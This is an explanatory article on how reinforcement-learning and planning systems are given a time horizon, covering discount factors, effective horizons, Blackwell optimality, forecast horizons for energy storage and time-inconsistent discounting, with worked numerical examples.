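# How far ahead an automated decision should look: choosing a time horizon, from seconds to a year

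## What a time horizon is and how a machine is given one

A time horizon is how far into the future someone looks when comparing the consequences of possible actions. People usually set one without noticing, such as when they judge a purchase by its effect on next month's bank balance or next year's. A computer program that chooses actions by their consequences must be given a horizon explicitly. The consequences of most actions have no natural end, so the program must either stop adding them up at some point or give the later ones less weight. A few seconds may be enough for a car changing lanes, while decisions about how to keep a service's users may require a horizon of months.

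A phone app with a message for a user, such as a note about a colleague's work anniversary, must either send it now or hold it back. A minute after sending it, the app's operator can observe only whether the user tapped on it. After a week, the operator can count how often the user opened the app and check whether they turned notifications off. After a year, the operator can check whether they still use the app. These results can favor different choices, so changing the horizon can reverse the decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind at LinkedIn, and the terms for its parts make up most of the basic vocabulary.

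### Steps, rewards and two horizons

Every few hours the LinkedIn system checks the queue of messages waiting for a user and either sends the top one or leaves it there. Each round of observing, acting and receiving a reward is a *step*. The *reward* is a number measuring how good the step's outcome was. Here it records whether the user visited the site before the next step. In the team's simulator, a step lasts four hours and a visit in that time earns 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning, the field these terms come from, is the study of programs that learn a good policy from the rewards they receive.

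The usual mathematical frame is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. A program can therefore predict a delayed effect only if the state records its cause. If too many messages today make a user weary next week, the state must contain something like a count of recent messages. Yuan and colleagues included the number of notifications each user had received over the past week. Without such a count, a longer horizon would not have helped much.

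The *planning horizon* is the period the system considers when it chooses, and the *evaluation horizon* is the period over which people judge the result. The two can differ. LinkedIn's earlier rule estimated the chance of a visit within a set time, with and without a message, and sent the message if the relative gain passed a threshold. That set time was its planning horizon. The company then compared this rule with the learned policy over a full week of real use, which was the evaluation horizon. The learned policy produced 0.30% more sessions from 3.49% fewer notifications. Yuan and colleagues say that a one-year scope is the interesting next question and that the cost of measurement is the obstacle.

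Poole and Mackworth, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), sort agents (their word for anything that acts, from a thermostat to a company) by planning horizon:

- A non-planning agent takes no account of the future.
- A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages. A doctor with time for one test before treatment has two stages to plan, the test and the treatment. An agent that looks only one step ahead is greedy, or *myopic*.
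- An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead until a task is finished, without knowing beforehand how many steps that will take. A robot on its way to a room plans the route and ignores what it will do on arrival.
- An infinite-horizon planner plans as if it will run for ever. The module that keeps a legged robot upright is of this kind, since the robot can still fall over after it has found its balance.

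A single machine can have several kinds of horizon. In the book's delivery robot, the balancing module may have an infinite horizon, the job of bringing coffee to a particular person an indefinite one, and a plan for the next few hours a finite one.

### Cut-off and discounting

With an infinite horizon, the sum of rewards may have no finite value, and then two policies that both keep producing rewards cannot be ranked by their totals. If the horizon is finite, someone still has to choose its length.

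The plainest answer is a cut-off. The program adds the rewards of the next H steps and ignores the rest:

r(0) + r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H−1)

where r(k) is the reward k steps ahead. A reward at the last step inside the cut-off counts in full, and a reward one step later counts for nothing. The end point can be a fixed date, such as the end of a game, or it can move forward with every step so that the program always looks H steps ahead.

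A moving cut-off can make a machine postpone a reward forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which a machine may collect a prize once, at any step it chooses, and the prize is worth (k−1)/k at step k. Suppose the machine considers only the present step and the next. At step 2 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 3 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the machine never collects the prize, even though it always plans to collect it at the next step.

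The standard alternative is discounting. Every reward counts, but each step of delay multiplies its weight by the same number γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, which lies between 0 and 1:

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …

A reward k steps ahead therefore has weight γ^k, and if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the weighted sum is always finite. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces this method to the discounted utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. In Hutter's example with γ = 0.99, waiting is better until step 10, when collecting at once and waiting one more step are equally good. From step 11 on, collecting is better. The machine ends up with a prize of at least 0.9. Its plan stays the same along the way because the relative weight of any two future steps doesn't change as time passes.

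*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) covers both formulas by defining a discount function as a list of non-negative weights, one per step, with a finite total. A cut-off at a fixed date is a run of equal weights followed by zeros, and in ordinary discounting each weight is γ times the one before.

A designer who uses discounting still chooses a horizon by setting γ, even though no H appears in the formula. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that every damping of later rewards introduces a time scale. The designer still has to work out which time scale a given γ amounts to.

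### How far a discount factor reaches

The usual summary of a discount factor γ is its *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … (If the sum is S, then γS is the same sum without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ).) With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total, the same as under a cut-off at 100 steps.

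*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) interprets the weight on a step as the probability that the process is still running when that step comes. If each step has a 1% chance of being the last, the weights are those of γ = 0.99. Under this interpretation, the effective horizon is the expected length of a run, which is 100 steps in this example.

When γ is close to 1, a small change in it makes a large difference to the effective horizon. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) chose test values of γ that roughly doubled the effective horizon each time. Doubling it from 2 steps to 4 raises γ from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it from 256 steps to 512 raises γ only from 0.996 to 0.998.

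The *half-life* is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much, or the t for which γ^t = 1/2. Solving for t gives ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 69 steps when γ = 0.99. For values of γ close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 of the effective horizon. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) defines the half-life for the fading of past outcomes, where the arithmetic is the same.

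The half-life also divides the total weight in half. The weights from step k onward add up to γ^k/(1−γ), and all the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ), so the share that lies k or more steps ahead is γ^k, which is also the weight of a single reward k steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls within the first 69 steps. Hutter calls this halfway point the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". In older papers "effective horizon" may mean either, so readers should check which is meant.

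Some purposes require covering more than half of the weight. The *ε-effective horizon* is the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε (epsilon) of the weight, where ε is a small number the designer picks. For ordinary discounting, it is the smallest whole number k for which γ^k is at most ε. With γ = 0.99, covering 95% of the weight takes 299 steps and covering 99% takes 459.

Leike proves that a calculation that stops at the ε-effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) relies on a bound of the same form. The guarantee holds when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the total weight is also scaled to 1. If one rare disaster sets the bottom of the reward scale, the everyday differences between policies may all be smaller than ε, and an error of ε is then large enough to matter.

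### An effective horizon is not a boundary

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. The share of total weight beyond k steps is γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, about 37% of the weight (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366) lies beyond step 100. The share is about the same for any long horizon, because it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as γ approaches 1. It is noticeably smaller only for very short horizons. With γ = 0.5, for example, the effective horizon is 2 steps and the share beyond it is 25%.

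A cut-off at 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 have the same total weight but spread it very differently. The cut-off reaches 95% of its weight after 95 steps, while discounting takes 299. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot or will not plan further than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. This is a fair rule of thumb but too strong if taken literally, since 36% of the weight is still to come at step 20. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* makes the safer claim that rewards *far beyond* the effective horizon drop out. Even a reward that distant can matter if it is large enough. When γ is 0.99, a reward 300 steps away, or three effective horizons, still has a weight of 0.049, so a loss of 1,000 at that distance lowers today's total by 49.

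### From steps to clock time

A discount factor applies per step, so the length of time it covers depends on how often the system acts. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 10 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 100 days for a system that acts once a day. The corresponding half-lives are about 7 seconds and 69 days.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps covering 95% of the weight | Weight beyond the effective horizon | Effective horizon at ten steps a second | Effective horizon at one step a day |
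|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25% | 0.2 seconds | 2 days |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 35% | 1 second | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 37% | 10 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 37% | 100 seconds | 2.7 years |

The effective horizon in clock time is T/(1−γ), where T is the length of a step and γ is the discount factor. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this formula to OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. A step lasted 0.133 seconds of game time, and the paper gives a horizon of 180 seconds as γ = 0.9993. Putting that γ back into the formula yields 190 seconds because it was rounded to four decimal places. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. At the same step length, that is a horizon of 14 minutes in a game that lasts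 40 minutes on average. The two discount factors differ by only about 0.0005, but the horizons differ by a factor of more than four, which is a good reason to state a horizon in minutes or days and calculate γ from it.

The step length of a running system can also change. With four-hour steps, as in the LinkedIn simulator, a week is 42 steps, and an effective horizon of one week needs a γ of about 0.976. If engineers then let the system decide every hour without changing γ, the effective horizon is still 42 steps, but these now last 42 hours. To keep a one-week horizon, they would have to raise γ to about 0.994, the fourth root of the old value, so that four one-hour steps discount as much as one four-hour step did.

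Long horizons are hard to combine with short steps. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a one-year effective horizon with one-second steps needs γ of about 1 − 3.2×10⁻⁸. Much machine-learning software uses 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent that value exactly. The nearest value they can represent is 1 − 6.0×10⁻⁸, so a program that stores γ in this format has an effective horizon of 194 days.

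## How the horizon changes which action looks best

Changing γ or a cut-off affects what a system does only if it changes which action ranks highest. Two small decision problems in the paper by Samiei and colleagues isolate this effect. Each has a single choice between left and right, and the rewards that follow are certain, so only the horizon can change which choice is better.

### Two forks

In the "hazard fork", going left pays 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Going right pays 0, then 50, then −50. Under discounting, left is worth 10 and right is worth

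50γ − 50γ²

Right is better when 50γ(1−γ) exceeds 10, which happens only when γ is between (1 − √0.2)/2 and (1 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.276 and 0.724. When γ is low, the 50 has too little weight to make right the better choice. When γ is in the middle range, the 50 keeps a good part of its weight, while the loss that follows it has noticeably less. When γ is high, both have nearly their full weight and nearly cancel.

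| How far the system looks | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 1 step | 10 | 0 | Left |
| Cut-off at 2 steps | 10 | 50 | Right |
| Cut-off at 3 steps or more | 10 | 0 | Left |
| γ = 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| γ = 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

Lengthening the horizon can change which action looks best and then change it back. An engineer who tried only cut-offs of one and two steps would see the choice change from left to right, and might conclude that right is the far-sighted option, but with a cut-off of three steps the choice is left again.

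Subtracting the left branch from the right at each step gives −10, +50, −50, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, two options can tie at no more values of γ than there are sign changes. So if an action's costs all come before its benefits, its ranking against a rival can reverse at most once as γ rises. More reversals require gains and losses that alternate, as when a price cut reduces revenue now, brings in subscribers next month and loses them when the old price returns.

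In the "trap-jackpot fork", the better action changes only once as γ increases. As before, going left gives a reward of 10 immediately. Going right gives 200 after a four-step delay, which is worth 200γ⁴. The two are equal when γ⁴ = 0.05, so γ is about 0.47 (Samiei and colleagues round this to 0.5 in their text). The system goes left below that value and right above it.

At γ = 0.47 the effective horizon is only 1.9 steps, yet the system already chooses a jackpot of 200 four steps away because it is so large. If the jackpot were 20, γ would have to reach 0.84, an effective horizon of 6.3 steps, for the system to choose it. A cut-off, by contrast, must cover five steps to include the jackpot, whatever its size. So no fixed conversion between cut-offs and discount factors will preserve every choice.

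The right horizon can also change even when the rewards stay the same size. Samiei and colleagues describe a version of the jackpot problem in which the system can collect both rewards. Picking up the small one on the way saves steps, but if the jackpot disappears after a time limit, the system must go for the jackpot first. To handle this, they use a method that learns how to mix several horizons.

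### Why gathering information can look worthless

Some actions are useful only because they improve a later choice. A medical test costs money today, and its benefit comes when a doctor picks the treatment. If the horizon ends before the treatment, the test counts only as a cost. Experiments in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) show that such an action can look not worth taking even when the horizon includes the next decision.

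In the Diagnosis task, a system must work out which of four conditions is present. Each of the two available tests divides the conditions into two pairs and points to the correct pair 80% of the time. Running a test subtracts 1 from the system's score, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50.

A system that looks one test ahead runs each test once and stops, because a single repeat can't improve its decision. If the second result agrees with the first, the diagnosis becomes more certain but stays the same. If the results disagree, the possibilities the test distinguishes are equally likely again, and the original diagnosis is still as good as any other. The system therefore counts only the cost of the repeat. Two repeats can improve the decision, because the diagnosis can change if both contradict the first result, but a system has to look two tests ahead to count that benefit.

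The myopic system was right in 64.2% of 5,000 trials, close to the 64% expected from two tests at 80% accuracy (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). A planner that looked three steps ahead ran 5.9 tests on average and was right in 89.2% of trials.

Several observations can also be worth making together when one alone is not. In the Tileworld task, the system must pick the one correct tile on a grid, with the same rewards as in Diagnosis. Each scan carries a penalty of 1 and indicates, with 80% accuracy, which half of the grid holds the tile. On a grid of 64 tiles, a blind guess is right with probability 1/64. Each scan along a new dividing line halves the candidates but is right only 80% of the time, so it multiplies the best guess's chance of being right by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A right guess earns 60 more than a wrong one, so one scan adds 60 × (1.6/64 − 1/64), or 0.56, to the expected reward, which is less than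 its penalty. Two scans add 1.46 for a penalty of 2, and three add 2.90 for a penalty of 3. It takes four scans to produce a net gain, adding 5.21 for a penalty of 4. Six scans add 14.79 for a penalty of 6.

A planner that looks only two scans ahead should therefore never start scanning. In 600 trials by Cooper and Velasquez, the two-step planner didn't scan once, and it found the tile 1.5% of the time, the same rate as blind guessing. On a grid of 36 tiles, where two scans gain 2.6 for a cost of 2, the same planner averaged about 16 scans per trial and found the tile in 74% of trials.

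One remedy is to reward information itself. Cooper and Velasquez do this with *expected free energy*, a quantity from active inference, a theory of perception and action. In their version, the system receives a bonus equal to the expected drop in its uncertainty from each observation. On the 64-tile grid, the planner with this bonus still looked only two steps ahead but found the tile about two-thirds of the time.

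They also ran both kinds of planner at four values of γ to test how the bonus interacts with discounting. Besides Diagnosis, they used a task called Bandit, in which one of four options gives a reward of 10, the others give 1, and an inspection subtracts 0.5. The table gives the success rate of the planner with the bonus minus that of the reward-only planner, in percentage points.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Gap on Diagnosis | Gap on Bandit |
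|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | +7.0 | +22.0 |
| 1 | no limit | +7.8 | +16.2 |

Each planner had 500 trials at each setting, so chance alone could explain the gaps at γ = 0.9 and 0.95 but is unlikely to explain those at 0.99. In a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, the gap stayed below one point at every γ.

Cooper and Velasquez attribute the change to heavy discounting, which they say shortens the effective horizon below the number of observations needed. That can't be the whole explanation, since γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps and neither planner averaged more than 10 tests on Diagnosis. Delay probably matters too, because every inspection postpones the final reward by a step. When that reward is 10, a step of delay lowers its discounted value by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, which equals the penalty for the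 inspection itself, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

A higher success rate can also add little reward. On Diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the planner with the bonus ran about four more tests per trial, and the reward lost to those tests offset almost all the gain from better diagnoses. The average reward was −1.56 with the bonus and −1.65 without it. On Bandit, the bonus raised the reward more, from 5.53 to 6.23.

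### When the reversals stop

In the hazard fork, left is the best choice for every γ above 0.724. A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines the *Blackwell threshold* as the smallest value above which any policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell optimal. The threshold is 0.724 for the hazard fork and 0.473 for the jackpot fork.

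Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard than maximizing the average reward per step over an endless future. Rewards that occur only a finite number of times don't affect that average. Both branches of each fork average zero, so they tie on average reward, but one still ranks higher under Blackwell optimality.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains why a Blackwell optimal policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. There are then only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and any two such functions are either identical or cross a finite number of times. Because there are finitely many pairs of policies, there is a last crossing below γ = 1, and the ranking never changes beyond it. A designer who knows this threshold can find a Blackwell optimal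 policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any γ between the threshold and 1.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many states. One example is Hutter's growing prize, which is worth (k−1)/k at step k. Collecting at step k and waiting one more step are equally good when γ = 1 − 1/k², so at γ = 0.9999 the best time to collect is around step 100. That time keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all high values of γ.

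Even when the threshold exists, a designer may not be able to find it. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives the example of a corridor. A system can stay at one end and collect a small reward at every step, or walk H steps to the other end, earning nothing on the way, and then collect a large reward at every step. If the rewards are 0.01 and 1, staying is worth 0.01/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. Walking is better when γ exceeds a threshold of 0.01^(1/H), which is 0.955 for a corridor of 100 steps and 0.9954 for one of 1,000.

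Calculating this threshold requires the length of the corridor and the size of both rewards, and a system that learns by trial and error usually starts with neither. Denis says that practitioners most often set γ at around 0.9 without giving a reason. With γ = 0.9, the system would walk to the large reward only if it were at most 43 steps away.

Even when γ is above the threshold, an approximate calculation may choose the wrong action. In the 100-step corridor with γ = 0.96, walking is worth 0.42 and staying is worth 0.25. The gap is less than 1% of 25, the largest total possible anywhere in the problem. An algorithm whose policy can fall short of the best by up to 1% of that total could return either one.

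Setting γ extremely close to 1 is the obvious precaution, but it can take a lot of computation because standard solution methods need more work as the effective horizon grows. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with n states and random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows like 2^(n/3), so adding 30 states multiplies it by about 1,000. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can find Blackwell optimal policies for the two-player games they study in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

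Choosing a discount factor γ is easier for a fixed, finite set of problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to training models that reason through problems. Each problem has its own threshold below 1, so any γ above the largest threshold works for the whole set. It may not work for a new problem, which may have a higher threshold.

### Forecast horizons

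Blackwell optimality assumes a complete description of the future, but the operator of a battery that buys and sells electricity has only a price forecast for the next few days. The operator would do better to ask how far ahead they need to know prices before later prices can no longer change what they should do today.

An energy storage operator may commit to decisions for an initial period, such as the next 24 hours, but plan over a longer one. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) calls the longer period a *forecast horizon* if the committed decisions are optimal for an endless future, whatever prices follow after the plan ends. The term comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling.

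Prat and colleagues illustrate the definition with plans of 36 and 48 hours. With the 36-hour plan, two continuations of the price curve lead to different schedules for the first day, so 36 hours is too short. With the 48-hour plan, the two continuations they try lead to the same first-day schedule. This doesn't prove that 48 hours is enough, because the definition covers every possible continuation.

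Their main result replaces this endless list with two calculations. The operator solves the planning problem twice, once requiring the battery to end as empty as possible and once requiring it to end as full as possible. The planning horizon is a forecast horizon if and only if the two problems have optimal plans that leave the same amount of energy in the battery at the end of the committed period.

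To see how the test works, suppose a full battery holds 1 MWh and can fill or empty within an hour. A fifth of the energy bought is lost, so storing 1 MWh means buying 1.25 MWh. The price is €50 per MWh now and €45 in the next hour, and the operator must decide whether to sell now.

If a two-hour plan must end empty, the best choice is to sell now for €50. If it must end full, holding is better, because buying back 1.25 MWh at €45 per MWh would cost €56.25. The best choice depends on the required final charge, so two hours is too short.

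Now suppose the operator also knows that the price in the third hour is €30. Selling now is still best if the operator wants to end empty. It is also best if the operator wants to end full, because it can sell now for €50 and refill for €37.50. Three hours is therefore a forecast horizon, since no later price can make it wrong to sell now.

Prat and colleagues prove that forecast horizons don't always exist. In the battery example, suppose every later price in the forecast lies between €40 and €50. Refilling after a sale always costs more than €50, so a plan that must end full never sells, while a plan that must end empty sells now, no matter how many hours the forecast covers. The operator should hold if the price will rise above €50 before it falls below €40, and sell if it will fall below €40 first.

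When the test fails, the two energy levels are still useful. Prat and colleagues derive a limit on the loss from a horizon that is too short, and a small gap between the two levels means a small loss. The test assumes that the forecast within the planning horizon is correct, and it doesn't yet cover uncertain prices. The shortest sufficient horizon also depends on the prices, so an operator can calculate it for past days but only estimate it for tomorrow. Most studies of storage don't address how long the horizon needs to be, and Prat and colleagues report that authors often state one without justifying it.

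### Plans that a system abandons

A *time-inconsistent* system can change its plan even when everything has happened as it expected, only because the weights it gives to future rewards shift as time passes. By contrast, an operator who changes a plan because the price forecast has changed is responding to new information.

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, the same people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow (Lattimore and Hutter, *Time Consistent Discounting*, 2011). *Hyperbolic discounting* reproduces this pattern by giving a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where κ (kappa) sets how steeply the weights fall. The table compares hyperbolic discounting at κ = 0.2 with ordinary (geometric) discounting at γ = 0.95 per day.

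| Days until the $100 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a day later | Geometric: $100 | Geometric: $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 104.5 |

Under the hyperbolic rule, the $110 is worth more until five days before the $100 is due, and then the $100 is worth more. Under the geometric rule, the $110 is always worth 4.5% more, however far away the payments are. As *Being serious about non-commitment* notes, the passage of time alone can't reverse a preference when the discount rate is constant.

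Lattimore and Hutter prove that a rule is consistent if and only if the list of weights it uses at each step is a multiple of the original list over the dates that remain. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change how the options compare, so the old plan stays the best.

Geometric discounting is therefore the only consistent rule among those whose weights depend only on delay. The economist Robert Strotz first reached this result in 1955. Let w(d) be the weight on a reward d steps away. At step 1, the rewards due at steps 2, 3 and 4 have weights w(1), w(2) and w(3). One step later, the same rewards have weights w(0), w(1) and w(2). The two lists are multiples of each other only if w(1)/w(0), w(2)/w(1) and w(3)/w(2) all equal the same ratio, which is γ.

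A window that moves with the clock fails this condition. Suppose a system counts rewards from today and the next six days. Six days before the $100 is due, the window contains the $100 but not the $110, so the system chooses the $100. A day later the window contains both, and it chooses the $110. In Hutter's prize example, the same defect made a machine with a two-step window wait forever.

A system with a fixed end date doesn't change its preference as time passes. If it counts every reward up to day 31 and none after, it prefers the $110 from day 1 until it's paid. If its end date is day 30, it prefers the $100 throughout, though that may be a poor choice. A goal for "up to December 31" has a fixed end date, unlike a goal for "the next 90 days", whose end date moves forward each day. However, a system with the December 31 goal gives no weight to what happens in January.

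Discounting rules that attach weights to fixed dates are consistent over time, even when the weights aren't geometric. Leike uses such weights, so a reward at step 500 has the same weight whether the system is planning at step 1 or at step 400. One example, *power discounting*, gives step t a weight of t^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The relative difference in weight between neighboring steps shrinks as t grows, so the system looks further ahead the longer it runs.

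Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent using different rules for discounting future rewards. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that paid 1,000 after six steps without reward. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always following the path earned 33,000. With geometric discounting, the agent never changed its plan at any discount factor (γ) they tried. With hyperbolic discounting at one setting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It never set off in all 200 steps, behavior that Lamont and colleagues call "eternally procrastinating".

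At every other setting tested, the hyperbolic agent was consistent, either always taking the small reward or always following the path. An inconsistent rule therefore makes an agent depart from its plan only when two options are close enough in value for the shift in weights to reverse their ranking. The agent with power discounting took small rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the long path, but it never departed from its plan. So a change in behavior over time does not by itself show that a system is inconsistent.

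Most inconsistency in working systems is probably mild. Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs use a moving window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. They say serious problems seem rare because few games repeatedly offer a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that the loss, measured by the system's original weights, is at most a sum that depends on how much the weights change from step to step. Rounding errors in γ therefore do little harm. Cutting off geometric discounting at a fixed depth also creates a moving window, but the loss is small if the cutoff is late enough.

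If a system can't avoid a rule that makes its preferences change over time, it can at least plan for those changes. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who always intends to quit later and never does. A "sophisticated" decision-maker instead anticipates the changes and picks a plan that it will still want to follow.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a system at step 1 weights its next three rewards by 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 8, or continue and later choose between the reward sequences (1, 1, 3), worth 9 by its present weights, and (1, 3, 0), worth 5. A naive system continues, aiming for the sequence worth 9. At step 2, however, its weights on the two remaining rewards are 3 and 1, so taking 3 at once is worth 9 and taking 1 followed by 3 is worth only 6. It takes the 3 and ends up with the sequence it originally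 valued at 5. A system that foresees this takes the 4 at the start.

To use this kind of foresight, a system must know exactly how its weights will change, and even then it may find more than one suitable plan. For the growing prize with a two-step window, Lattimore and Hutter find two plans that the system would never want to abandon. One collects at odd-numbered steps and the other at even-numbered steps. Either plan keeps the system from waiting forever, but they yield different rewards, and the theory has no general rule for choosing between such plans. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use a consistent rule from the start.

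## Whether later consequences should count for less

A consistent discounting rule can still give later outcomes the wrong weight. Suppose an app reminds patients to take a drug that relieves pain at once but may damage their kidneys after eight months. An engineer might give the damage less weight for any of three reasons:

- It comes later, and later harm matters less. Economists call this *pure time preference*.
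- It may never happen.
- The patient's doctor will decide in the meantime whether to continue the drug.

The same discount factor γ can represent any of these reasons, so readers can't tell from its value alone which one the engineer had in mind.

### Pure time preference

The usual argument for pure time preference is that people are impatient, and a system acting for someone should arguably respect that impatience along with their other wishes. People pay interest to get things sooner, but interest rates are weak evidence of impatience because they also compensate lenders for risking the money and giving up other uses of it.

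The argument against counting later consequences for less is that a patient whose kidneys fail in eight months will be just as ill as one whose kidneys fail today. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a good thing has the same value whether it exists now or later. He thought people should usually prefer the nearer good, but only because they are more likely to obtain it.

For horizons of up to a year, this dispute hardly matters. Suppose an economist discounts at 3% a year, so that an outcome a year away has a weight of 1/1.03, or 0.971. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, and the matching factor per second is

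1 − ln(1.03)/31,600,000 ≈ 1 − 9.4×10⁻¹⁰

This discount factor has a half-life of 23 years and an effective horizon of 34 years. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 per second has a half-life of 69 seconds.

| Delay | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at γ = 0.99 per day | Weight at γ = 0.99 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | over 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 2×10⁻¹⁶ |
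| 1 day | 0.9999 | 0.99 | about 10⁻³⁷⁷ |
| 30 days | 0.998 | 0.74 | effectively 0 |
| 1 year | 0.971 | 0.026 | effectively 0 |

At 3% a year, impatience can reverse a choice between a benefit now and one a year away only if the later benefit is less than 3% larger. A factor of γ = 0.99 per day discounts far less than the same factor per second, but it still amounts to an annual rate of about 3,800%. A program that stored the 3% annual rate as a per-second factor in a 32-bit floating-point number would not discount at all, because the factor would round to exactly 1.

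Pure time preference therefore can't justify the discount factors that machines use. For consequences within a year, only uncertainty, the limits of computation or responsibility can justify a short horizon.

### Uncertainty

If the discount factor γ is the chance that a process continues for another second, a value of 0.99 means the process lasts 100 seconds on average. That might be right for a maneuver in traffic, but it is too short for a course of medical treatment.

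Discounting for uncertainty can also count the same uncertainty twice. If the app's model already gives kidney damage a probability of 2%, the expected harm is 2% of the full harm. Multiplying that by a discount factor as well treats the damage as less likely than the model predicts.

The alternative is to give each possible effect its own probability. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, compares an action that will almost certainly have a fairly good result next year with one that has a very small chance of a moderately good result the year after. The date alone doesn't determine how likely either result is. Rent will almost certainly be due next month, but the chance that a user taps on a message in the next minute may be close to 50%.

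Smart concedes that people often can't put numbers on such probabilities. He thinks it meaningless to give a figure for the chance of a new war, and he says utilitarianism badly needs a method for assigning such figures. This is less of a problem for the operator of an app with a million users, who can count how often an outcome followed an action. Prediction errors that grow as a system looks further ahead are a separate reason for a shorter horizon.

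### Other people's choices

When someone else makes a decision after an action but before its outcome, part of the responsibility may pass to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes *causal responsibility*, which requires only that an agent's action helped cause the outcome, from *role responsibility*, which covers the duties of a position. The reminder app may be one cause of the kidney damage, but the doctor has the duty to monitor the patient's kidneys. An app that took on the doctor's job might withhold reminders based on its own poor medical predictions.

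However, the app is still a cause of the damage, and its operator can often predict what other people will choose. LinkedIn's users freely choose to turn off notifications, but a notification system should take such results into account.

Responsibility also doesn't decline steadily with time. Another driver's reaction can contribute to a crash within a second of a lane change, while a badly fitted valve can leak for months without anyone else's decision playing a part. A designer who wants to leave certain outcomes to other people should exclude those outcomes by name, because a discount factor lowers the weight of everything that happens later, including harm that nobody else is watching for.

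### Effects too distant to foresee

Philosophers have long asked how to compare actions by their consequences when those consequences never end. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, says that to prove an action is a duty, someone would have to know all its effects, and those of every alternative, throughout an infinite future. Nobody knows this, so people can at most work out which of a few likely alternatives has better effects in the near future. Moore observes that they generally think they have acted rationally if they expect a balance of good "within a few years or months or days".

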